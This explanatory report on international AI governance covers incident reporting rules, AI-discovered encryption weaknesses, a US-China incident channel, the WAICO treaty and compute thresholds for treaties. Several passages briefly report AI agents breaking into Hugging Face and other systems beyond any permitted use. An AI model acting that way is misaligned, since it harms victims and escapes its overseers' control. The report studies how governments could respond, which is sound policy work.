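The EU and California have rules on reporting AI incidents, but neither set of rules creates a worldwide warning system. Developers that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models to the EU's AI Office within five days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Its definition of such an incident mostly concerns death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it might not cover a break-in that hurt nobody.

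A quick technical report to other developers could have prompted them to check whether their own test systems were connected to the internet. This might have prevented some of the other break-ins, depending on when they happened, which may have been long before the companies disclosed them.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began privately telling US officials that their AI was progressing unexpectedly fast on mathematics that could help break encryption. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes an Axios report on these talks. The companies spoke to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects classified US networks, and to the government's center for AI testing. The administration asked them to pause the work, but it is unclear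 whether they all did.

The public warning came on 2 December, when the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers. In a joint statement the same day, the US agencies ONCD, NSA and CISA disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

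The United States told Britain about the discovery through classified channels, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He would not identify the algorithms, and referred questions about who made the discovery to the NSA.

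Two days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had "promptly" told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot work out how long other countries went without a warning.

The timing caused confusion. On 30 November, Anthropic had announced a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards, though independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. Two days later, the NSA told people to adopt those standards quickly because of a different, secret discovery. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the threat, and that cryptocurrency prices plunged.

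In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) criticizes the choice of who was told. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets US civilian cryptography standards, published one short statement late on 3 December and named no algorithms. Meanwhile, the head of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, posted that his firm had been briefed, and independent experts tried to infer the problem from the NSA's advice. Soghoian worries that panic will lead to rushed upgrades, which can take down important systems.

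Some of the secrecy was justified, because the details of a cryptographic flaw would help attackers, whereas news of a reactor accident does not help anyone cause another. A government can reduce this problem by telling others which systems to replace, and how soon, without explaining the attack. The American warning did this only in part. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details, plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, while Britain has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for its highest-priority systems. Britain may be right, since about 70 percent of its internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. But a country without access to American intelligence has much less information to base that choice on.

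The table compares the handling of these AI cases with the older rules.

| Step | Nuclear accidents | Disease outbreaks | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | A release that could affect another country's safety | Two of four questions answered yes | No binding worldwide definition |
| Who must report | The state responsible for the facility | The state where the event occurs | Some companies, under regional or state rules |
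| How fast | "Forthwith" | Within 24 hours of the assessment | Five days for serious breaches under the EU code |
| To whom | Affected states and the IAEA | WHO | The public, for most break-ins; the US government first, for cryptography |
| Who assesses it | Mainly the reporting state | WHO, with outside experts | Developers and METR; the NSA for cryptography |
| Who may act | The affected state, with help if it asks | Each state; WHO recommends | Developers and national governments |

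### What the United States and China agreed

On 20 September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the proposal left out chip export controls.

Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended five days later, and both governments published what they had agreed. The two texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), contain two commitments on AI: a dialogue on its risks and benefits, with the next exchange in or by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese one uses "AI". The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC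 News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Neither passage defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. A week after the summit, Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026) still described the system as something the United States was going to propose. Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides had agreed to establish a direct channel for serious incidents and expected to share best practices for testing models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* found no public explanation of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

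Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Both governments had put a narrower understanding in writing in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

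A working channel could keep US officials from mistaking an accident for an attack. If AI agents from a Chinese laboratory broke into an American power company, a quick call from Beijing could explain what had happened and help the company stop the agents, provided that Washington believed it. But governments do not always answer. In February 2023, China's defense ministry declined a call from the US defense secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The agreement on the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow specified the equipment and the cable route. The published AI texts have no comparable details, though Washington and Beijing may have settled some in private.

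### An international incident body

Most proposals would do more to help governments learn from incidents than respond to them. LawAI describes a plan by Mulgan and others for a Global AI Observatory, which would keep a standardized incident database and a register of crucial AI systems, and publish a yearly report. The OECD already has a monitor that collects incidents from news reports. It defines incidents as events that cause harm, and hazards as events that plausibly could. Researchers can use such records to find patterns, but a monitor based on news reports can only record an emergency after journalists have reported it.

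A body for emergencies would need contact points staffed around the clock, a short reporting form and a list of people at each developer who can shut a model down. It could build on FIRST, a network founded in 1990 that connects hundreds of computer emergency teams around the world. Several alert levels would let officials send an early warning without declaring a full emergency. No developer can shut down every copy of an open-weight model, so in those cases the body could do little more than help potential victims protect themselves.

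The main objection is that companies and governments will hide events that damage them. Honest reporting can hurt those who do it. South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned travelers from southern Africa. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026. Such lawsuits encourage companies to improve their safeguards, but also to reveal less about the next incident.

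The events of 2026 show that companies sometimes report their own failures, though nobody knows how many they kept secret. Break-ins at other companies are harder to hide because the victim may notice. An incident inside a developer's own network, like the one at OpenAI on 19 July, may leave no evidence outside the company. An AI body should therefore accept reports from victims, employees and outside researchers, as WHO accepts unofficial reports of disease.

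A system for reporting AI incidents could also borrow from the one NASA has run since 1976, which collects confidential safety reports from American pilots and others. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. An AI version might protect companies from fines for a late or incomplete first report while leaving them liable for the harm. That would do little about government secrecy. If the NSA decided that a cryptographic weakness was too dangerous to share, an international body could ask for advice on protecting other countries' systems, but it could not force the United States to give any.

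## Membership, voting and funding

A body for AI incidents would need members who send it reports, a procedure for making decisions and money to pay its staff. States normally settle these matters in an organization's founding treaty. These clauses often make an organization's powers narrower than its stated aims suggest.

### Who may join

Some organizations admit almost any state. A UN member can join the WHO by accepting its constitution, and members can admit other countries by majority vote. Open membership makes sense for disease control, because an outbreak in a country outside the system can endanger everyone. But the members may have little in common politically, and any text they can all accept is likely to be vague.

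The Council of Europe admits only European states that accept the rule of law and human rights. Like-minded members can agree on stricter rules, but restricting membership in this way may exclude the governments that most worry them. The Council expelled Russia in March 2022, less than a month after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the European Convention on Human Rights stopped applying to Russia that September. Russians therefore cannot complain to the Council's court about what their government has done since then.

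An institution may also base a country's say in decisions on what the country can do. Any UN member may join the Antarctic Treaty, but countries that joined after its founding get a say only if they do substantial research in Antarctica, for instance by running a station there. About half of the members have a say. A similar rule for AI might reserve votes for states with frontier developers. That group could be as small as the United States and China, which would simplify talks on training limits, but most of the world's people would live in countries without a vote.

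### How members decide

Tuvalu has about 10,000 people and India has 1.4 billion, but each has one vote in the UN General Assembly. Large countries accept this partly because most of the Assembly's resolutions do not bind them. The International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble, gives more votes to members with larger economies. The United States has about 16.5 percent of the votes, and the most important decisions need 85 percent, so it can block them alone.

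Giving a leading country more votes can persuade it to share a technology, as it did with Intelsat. For AI, the obvious way to weight votes would be by computing power. But the United States has most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so under that rule it could outvote all other countries combined.

The International Cocoa Agreement avoids this problem by dividing members into exporters and importers. Each group has 1,000 votes, and the organization counts each group's votes separately. Under the text published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, the chair also alternates between the groups each cocoa year. An AI organization could apply the same arrangement to countries that develop frontier models and countries that mainly use them.

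The World Trade Organization decides by consensus. A decision passes if no member at the meeting formally objects, so every member has a veto. Since 2017 the United States has used its veto to block new judges for the body that hears appeals in trade disputes, which has been unable to take cases since December 2019. The Bay of Bengal Programme, a small fisheries organization, normally decides by a majority of the votes cast, according to BOBP-IGO. A majority can act despite objections, though a government that loses an important vote may ignore the result or leave.

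An organization can use different voting rules for different decisions. Under the European Space Agency's convention (reproduced by JAXA, the Japanese space agency), a majority of members can approve the shared program, but all of them must agree on how much money it gets for the next five years.

### Who pays

The UN pays for its regular budget with assessed dues, on a scale that mainly reflects national income. For 2025 to 2027 the United States owes 22 percent and China about 20 percent. Dues give an organization a predictable income if members pay them, but the UN can do little when they don't. A country can lose its vote in the General Assembly once it owes two full years of dues.

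The WHO shows the risk of depending on donations. By 2022 dues covered less than a fifth of its budget, and donors had reserved much of the rest for purposes they chose. Members agreed that year to raise their dues in stages. In January 2025 the United States, the largest contributor, announced that it would leave, and the WHO cut its planned budget for the next two years by 21 percent, to $4.2 billion.

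An AI organization that relied on gifts would also have a conflict of interest, because some of the richest potential donors are the companies it might have to criticize.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has open membership, gives each country a vote and draws money from several sources. Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed it at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and the first 29 states signed the founding agreement there a year later. According to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), eight more signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.

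China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports. On 10 November, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that the agreement had 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify it. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so it was not yet in force on that date.

Magliveras goes through the agreement article by article. It covers only civilian AI and gives WAICO six functions:

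- Match members that need AI products or services with members that can supply them.
- Help countries build the skills and infrastructure to use AI.
- Align national strategies, rules and technical standards.
- Encourage joint research and open-source development.
- Promote global AI governance in line with the UN's work.
- Cooperate with other international organizations.

None of WAICO's listed functions involves inspecting developers or limiting what they build. Magliveras thinks WAICO might one day issue binding principles, which the UN would find hard to ignore. That is possible, but the listed functions are closer to those of a development agency that also runs a policy forum.

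WAICO would have a Council, which would make decisions, elect its own chair and approve new members, and a Secretariat, which would carry out the Council's decisions. Any state may apply to join, and the agreement sets no criteria for membership. According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, the Council may also admit non-member states and intergovernmental organizations as observers. A member can leave with at least a year's notice but must still pay the dues it owes.

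The Council will set those dues using the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The Council can also consider each member's level of development and ability to pay. The postal union has ten ordinary classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. A country in the top class pays 50 times as much as one in the lowest ordinary class. If one WAICO member paid 50 units and 28 others paid one unit each, the large member would supply 64 percent of the dues but have one vote in 29. The real split would probably be less extreme, since countries such as Brazil and Russia would pay more than the minimum.

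WAICO can also earn money from joint projects and accept gifts from governments, companies and individuals. The Council must approve each gift, and gifts may not distort the organization's aims. These rules protect WAICO only if Council members are willing to turn down a large donor.

### Counting votes in the Council

The Council needs a quorum of two-thirds of all members before it can decide anything. Members must try to reach consensus. If they can't, a decision passes with two-thirds of the members present and voting. Both figures round up:

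quorum = ⅔ × number of members

votes needed = ⅔ × number of members voting

Two-thirds of 29 members is 19.33, so 20 must attend. If exactly 20 attend and all vote, a decision needs 14 votes, because two-thirds of 20 is 13.33. Magliveras gives the number as 13, but 13 is only 65 percent of 20.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only the quorum attends and votes | Votes needed if every member votes |
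|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

At a poorly attended meeting, slightly less than half of the members could pass a decision. If all 38 members voted, any 13 could block one. China could not pass or block a decision by itself.

These numbers will be smaller at first, because a country that has signed but not ratified is not yet a member. Magliveras warns that with three members, a single vote in favor could be enough. This could happen only if everyone else at the meeting abstained and the Council did not count abstentions as votes. If two or three members voted, at least two would have to be in favor.

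A more realistic concern is that China and a few others could set the Council's rules of procedure and financial regulations without most of the signatories. The Council will adopt these early on, and most signatories could take years to ratify.

### The study of fifteen AI instruments

In June 2026, a month before the signing, Guey and colleagues compared WAICO's proposed design with fourteen other AI agreements, laws and institutions. They recorded who may join each one and gave it a point for each of five features: a public charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. They then scored how strongly its founding text emphasizes various principles, using 0, 0.5 or 1 for each, and combined five of these scores into an index:

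orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

| Instrument or institution | Who may join | Orientation | Features in place (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Any state | +1.5 | 1 |
| UNESCO Recommendation on AI Ethics | Any state | +1.0 | 3 |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | Any state | 0.0 | 3 |
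| OECD AI Principles | States with the required capability | −1.0 | 4 |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | States with shared values | −1.0 | 3 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | States with shared values | −1.5 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | States in the region | −2.0 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative combine membership open to all with a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development. The 2023 initiative is a declaration, so WAICO would be the first standing organization to do so. In this sample, the bodies that select members by shared values lean toward rights and safety.

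That conclusion depends partly on how the index works. It adds three principles and subtracts two, so a text that fully emphasized all five would score +1 instead of 0. UNESCO's recommendation, which is also open to any state, scores exactly +1. Guey and colleagues place it near the center because it gives human rights a large role, but a slightly lower cutoff would group it with WAICO.

The researchers acknowledge other limits, including that they did not formally test whether different people would score the texts alike. Their sample of fifteen cases is also small, since an earlier survey found more than a hundred bodies. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, though the team published its data so that others can check or change the scores.

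The biggest limit of the scoring is that it relied on statements of intent for WAICO, which tend to be broader than negotiated texts. WAICO got only one of the five points for features in place. The signed agreement now provides for a secretariat, dues and voting rules, so a score based on its text would be much higher, even before WAICO starts work.

Guey and colleagues also predicted that WAICO would set no political condition for entry, attract mainly developing countries, and share few members with the Global Partnership on AI, a group committed to human rights and democratic values. Judging by the signing, all three predictions have held so far. Of the 37 countries on SESEC's list, only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia also belong to the partnership.

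### A voice for developing countries or a tool for China

The first argument for WAICO is that it includes countries missing from other AI bodies. Most of its signatories had no part in writing the OECD or G7 principles, and they can join WAICO without passing a political test. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended the signing, said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, cites a Chinese estimate that the first 37 signatories have nearly half of the world's land and people. China alone accounts for well over a third of those people.

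Guey and colleagues compare interpretations of WAICO and find most support for the one in which developing countries use it to agree on a common position and then take that position to larger forums. This could help governments that are too small to have much influence in UN negotiations on their own.

Critics see WAICO as a Chinese project with international members. China proposed it, will host it and was the first to ratify. China is also the only member whose companies build models near the frontier. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as part of a push to shape technology governance outside the UN, although the agreement promises to support the UN's work. SESEC compares it to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of infrastructure projects abroad, and asks whether members will in practice adopt standards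 led by China.

Equal votes give the other members some protection but do not prevent this kind of influence. If a government asks WAICO's matching service for a medical AI system, the supplier will often be Chinese, and the buyer may adopt the supplier's technical standards without a Council vote. The buyer may still be better off than it was with no supplier.

The benefits so far are mostly promises. At the conference in July, Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, or about eight places a year for each of roughly 130 countries. China made the pledge, not WAICO, so countries may feel grateful to Beijing rather than to WAICO.

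Some governments would rather not choose a side. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement three weeks after joining Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain coalition. In October it was the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories that had also signed the WAICO agreement, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. Its two national supercomputers run on American chips, and the first started late because Kazakhstan had to wait for a US export license. Kazakhstan also wants influence in WAICO, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev has offered to host its first meeting, according to Bland (2026) in *Tokayev Offers Astana to Host New Global AI Body's First Meeting*.

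WAICO has no rule against belonging to a rival group, but the United States may create one for Pax Silica members. An opinion article, *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026), describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, that would warn 35 partner countries that membership of Pax Silica might be incompatible with rival frameworks. The State Department had not sent the letter by early November and could still change the wording. If it enforced such a rule, a country that relied on American chips might have to leave WAICO.

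## Keeping rules up to date

A council vote can change an organization's budget or program, but changing the treaty behind it usually means asking every member to ratify the change, a process that can fail. Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 treaty on safety at sea six times between 1966 and 1973, according to *Conventions*, a guide from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. None took effect, because too few members formally accepted them. In 1974 governments adopted a new treaty that included all the changes.

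Negotiators have other ways to keep an agreement current, and these differ mainly in how much control each state gives up.

| Device | Who decides | How long it takes | Are objectors bound? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework treaty with later protocols | Each state, by ratifying | Often several years | No | The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer set no limits; the 1987 Montreal Protocol did |
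| Technical annex | An executive council, or all members if one objects | About 20 months in this example | Yes | New nerve agents on the chemical weapons schedules, November 2019 |
| Adjustment by vote | Two-thirds of members voting, with majorities of both richer and developing countries | About a year, including notice | Yes | Faster phase-out of HCFCs, September 2007 |
| Tacit acceptance | Members adopt a change, which takes effect unless enough of them object | Usually 18 to 24 months | No, if they object in time | Modernized rules for ships' distress systems, January 2024 |
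| List of controlled items | All members, by consensus | A yearly revision, then changes to national law | Nobody can be outvoted | Higher Wassenaar limit for computers, December 2002 |
| Review date | Members, usually by consensus | Every few years | Not without their agreement | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review, August 2022, which Russia kept from agreeing on a text |
| Expiry clause | Members, before the deadline | Fixed in advance | Depends on the treaty | Members extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in May 1995, binding all of them |
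| Delegation to experts | An agency advised by specialists | Three months' notice or more | Governments can opt out; sports bodies cannot | The World Anti-Doping Agency's ban on tramadol in competition, January 2024 |

### Ozone limits and nerve agents

The Vienna Convention committed governments to cooperate on ozone research without limiting any chemical, so they could join before they had agreed on cuts. But adding duties later can leave members with different obligations. By September 2007, 186 of the Montreal Protocol's 191 members had ratified its 1990 amendment but only 132 had ratified the 1999 one, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007) records.

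Adjustments avoid this problem for chemicals that the treaty already covers. Under Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), members must seek consensus and may vote only as a last resort. Their decision binds all members, normally six months after official notice. In 2007 members used this procedure to bring forward by about ten years the phase-out of HCFCs, which had replaced many of the older chemicals. The change took effect the following May. But to limit HFCs, which the treaty did not cover, members had to negotiate and ratify an amendment.

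Members of an AI treaty with a similar clause could lower a limit on training compute by vote. If the treaty covered only training, though, they might have to ratify an amendment before they could limit the compute used to run models. Negotiators could avoid some of the delay from ratification by naming both kinds of compute in the original treaty, even if they limited only one.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans all toxic chemicals intended for use as weapons, including ones not yet invented. Lawyers call this technology-neutral drafting, because the rule describes a purpose or effect instead of a particular technology. Novichok nerve agents were therefore already illegal as weapons when attackers used one to poison a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. But novichoks were not on the convention's schedules, the lists of chemicals that governments must declare and open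 to inspection.

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding them that October, according to OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). If the convention's executive council recommends a change and no member objects within 90 days, it is approved. Otherwise all members decide, by a two-thirds vote if they can't reach consensus. TribLive's *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list* reports that Russia dropped its initial objection after making its own proposal. Members adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019, and they took effect on 7 June 2020. These were the first additions since the convention came into force in 1997, according to Chemistry World.

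The general ban needed no update, but the list that inspectors work from was out of date for years. Negotiators of an AI agreement would probably need both kinds of rule. A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons could still apply as models change, but inspectors can't check for a purpose, so they would still need a list or a numerical threshold to decide where to look.

### When silence means consent

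IMO speeds up technical amendments by treating silence as acceptance. Under the 1974 safety treaty, an amendment takes effect on a fixed date unless objections come from more than a third of members or from members with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. This works well for subjects such as distress radios, where few governments want to stop the change.

Tacit acceptance has not worked for climate rules. In April 2025 IMO members approved draft limits on emissions from ships' fuel, with charges for ships that exceeded them. They planned to adopt the rules that October and let them take effect by tacit acceptance. Bloomberg (2025) reported that the United States then proposed requiring governments to opt in. The shipping association BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) explains that the draft contained fixed dates, beginning in January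 2028, and that waiting for governments to opt in could have pushed the start of the rules past those dates or stopped them altogether.

Members voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year without voting on the procedure, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*. They put off the decision again on 4 December 2026, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). Talks will continue from a weaker compromise text, and Carbon Brief, in *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), expects any measures to start in 2029 at the earliest.

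Tacit acceptance brings a rule into force sooner after members adopt it, but they still have to adopt it. It may even make adoption harder, because opponents know they won't get an easy second chance to stop the rule. Lowering a limit on AI training would cost some countries a great deal of money, so the climate rules are probably a better guide to how adoption would go than the rules on distress radios.

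### Lists that need everyone's agreement

In the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Any member can block a change to the control lists, whether it adds or removes an item. The arrangement isn't legally binding, so each government has to put agreed changes into its own rules. In December 2002, members agreed to raise the control level for computers from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). The United States put this into its regulations a year later, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

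In January 2002 the United States had already raised its own licensing threshold for computers sold to China, India, Russia and similar destinations to 190,000 MTOPS, without waiting for the others. According to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, State Department officials said that acting alone might make later agreements harder to reach.

Consensus became a bigger problem after Russia, a Wassenaar member, invaded Ukraine in 2022. The European Commission has complained that some members block new controls. In September 2024 the United States introduced controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment without waiting for Wassenaar, and offered easier licensing to countries that adopted similar ones. This was faster, but it left out countries that did not want to join. An AI body that needed consensus to update a list of restricted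 chips or models would face the same choice between waiting for its most reluctant member and letting a smaller group go ahead.

### The American supercomputer threshold

The United States has a long record of updating a numerical limit on computing. Maas dates the threshold of 195 MTOPS to 1991, while McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, give 1992. Exporters needed a license for anything faster. By 2001 the threshold for countries such as China and Russia was 85,000 MTOPS, and most other countries had no limit. Using the 1991 date:

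85,000 ÷ 195 ≈ 436 ≈ 2^8.8

120 months ÷ 8.8 ≈ 14 months per doubling

If the first threshold dates from 1992, the doubling time is about 12 months.

Officials kept raising the threshold because ordinary computers kept passing it. In 2004 a new desktop could perform 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the speed of the original "supercomputer". Under the old limit, exporters would have needed licenses to sell office equipment. But older computers still had military uses. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat an often-told story that engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a machine of 958 MTOPS. By 2001 a customer in China could buy a computer almost 90 times as fast as that machine without a license.

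Congress tried to make officials consider this. A law for the 1998 budget year required the president to report on foreign supply, military uses and national security before raising the threshold, and then wait six months. GAO found that the report behind the January 2002 increase dealt mainly with supply, and overestimated it. Officials had predicted that ten companies would be selling servers of about 190,000 MTOPS by early 2002. When GAO contacted the companies that spring, only one was making them. The prediction had come from the computer industry, which had asked for the increase.

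The unit of measurement also became outdated. Buyers could link several permitted computers into a cluster with more power than the limit allowed, and MTOPS was a poor measure of what such a cluster could do. In December 2005 Wassenaar members replaced it with a new measure. McLoughlin and Fergusson noted that the United States might need Congress to approve the switch, because lawmakers had written MTOPS into the statute. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by putting both the number and the unit in an annex.

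### Raising or lowering an AI threshold

For AI, the compute needed for a fixed capability keeps falling. If it falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years:

compute needed = compute needed now ÷ rᵗ

An estimate from 2023 put the fall at tenfold every two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues cited a yearly cut of two-thirds, which is a threefold fall. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical case in which AI's growing role in research doubles the pace.

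| Yearly fall | Now | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold (2023 estimate) | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| 3-fold (cited in 2025) | 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 9-fold (supposition) | 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²² |

The newer estimate hardly changes the result. But it is more than a year old, and AI now does much more of the research that produces these savings, so the estimate may be too low.

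To keep catching models with a given dangerous ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, officials therefore have to keep lowering the threshold. But to leave ordinary products alone they have to keep raising it, as the United States did with computers, because companies train ordinary models with more and more compute. One threshold can serve both purposes for a while. Suppose the compute needed to train a dangerous model starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and falls threefold a year, while ordinary models start at 10²⁴ and grow threefold a year. The gap shrinks ninefold a year, so they meet at 10²⁵ after about two years. From then on, a threshold low enough to catch the dangerous models also catches ordinary products. Officials would have to regulate all of them, accept the danger or use something other than compute to tell dangerous models from ordinary ones.

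### Compute thresholds now in law

No international agreement limits AI by compute as of December 2026, but several laws use compute thresholds to decide who has extra duties.

| Law | Threshold | Other conditions | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The European Commission can designate smaller models; developers can argue that a larger one poses no systemic risk | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six with an extension |
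| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | The strictest duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state agency from 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | The system must also be among the most advanced and able to seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights | The government, by decree |

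The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP already covers many more models than when it was set, and it can miss important ones. GPT-4 was one of very few models above the threshold when legislators agreed on it in 2023, but by the middle of 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that shook American technology stocks in January 2025, falls below the threshold, since it took only about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. The Commission could still designate such a model individually, whereas California's definition has no such exception.

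These laws mostly require companies to report, test and plan for risks. A threshold that is somewhat too low does limited damage, because companies waste only some time on harmless models. The same mistake would do much more damage in a treaty that banned training above a threshold, because it would prevent harmless models from being trained.

A threshold can also move without a vote. The unenforced US export rule of January 2025 on model weights exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model. As open-weight models improved, the controls would have loosened automatically. This design is sensible if the only aim is to avoid restricting what people can already download, but it would not help contain a capability that is dangerous no matter who has it.

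### Capability, developer or use

Regulators could test what a model can do instead of counting the compute used to train it. A model's abilities are closer to what regulators care about, and a rule based on them would not go out of date when training becomes more efficient. But current tests are unreliable, and regulators can test a model only once it exists, whereas a developer can estimate compute before training starts. Regulators could therefore use a low compute threshold to decide which models to test, and impose stricter duties on those that show dangerous abilities.

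Another option is to regulate the developer. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests choosing which companies to regulate by characteristics such as their spending on AI research and development. The rules would cover everything a regulated company does, including models kept for internal use, like the agents that broke into Hugging Face. They would miss a small laboratory that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model.

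Rules based on use apply when someone uses AI in a sensitive field. The EU's high-risk list, for example, includes hiring and credit scoring, and the Commission can amend it. Such rules don't depend on how anyone trained the system, so they go out of date slowly. They would not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, because nobody had put those agents to any listed use.

### How much flexibility states should accept

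The political scientists Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal argue in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001) that governments design agreements to suit the problem they face, and make them more flexible when the future is more uncertain. A government that can't predict how an agreement will affect it may refuse to sign something permanent. A time limit, an escape clause or a simple way to amend the rules protects the government if the agreement turns out badly for it.

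The Non-Proliferation Treaty fits this account. The United States and the Soviet Union proposed a treaty of unlimited duration, but countries including Italy and West Germany did not want to renounce nuclear weapons forever without knowing how the treaty would work. They compromised on a 25-year term, after which a majority of members would decide whether to extend the treaty. Members made it permanent in 1995, after they had seen it in operation.

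In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Koremenos later tested the theory on a random sample of 234 agreements and found that those made under greater uncertainty were more likely to have a limited duration. This is better evidence than a few well-known cases, though researchers had to judge how uncertain each situation was. It is also stronger evidence about how states write agreements than about whether flexible agreements work. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention had a simplified procedure for updating its schedules from the beginning, but members added nothing to them for 22 years.

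Making rules easier to change can weaken commitment to them. A company deciding whether to pay for cleaner ships, or for safer ways to train AI, needs to believe that the rules will still apply when the investment pays off. An easy procedure for tightening limits may strengthen that belief, but states can often use the same procedure to loosen them. States may also comply less carefully if they expect to renegotiate soon.

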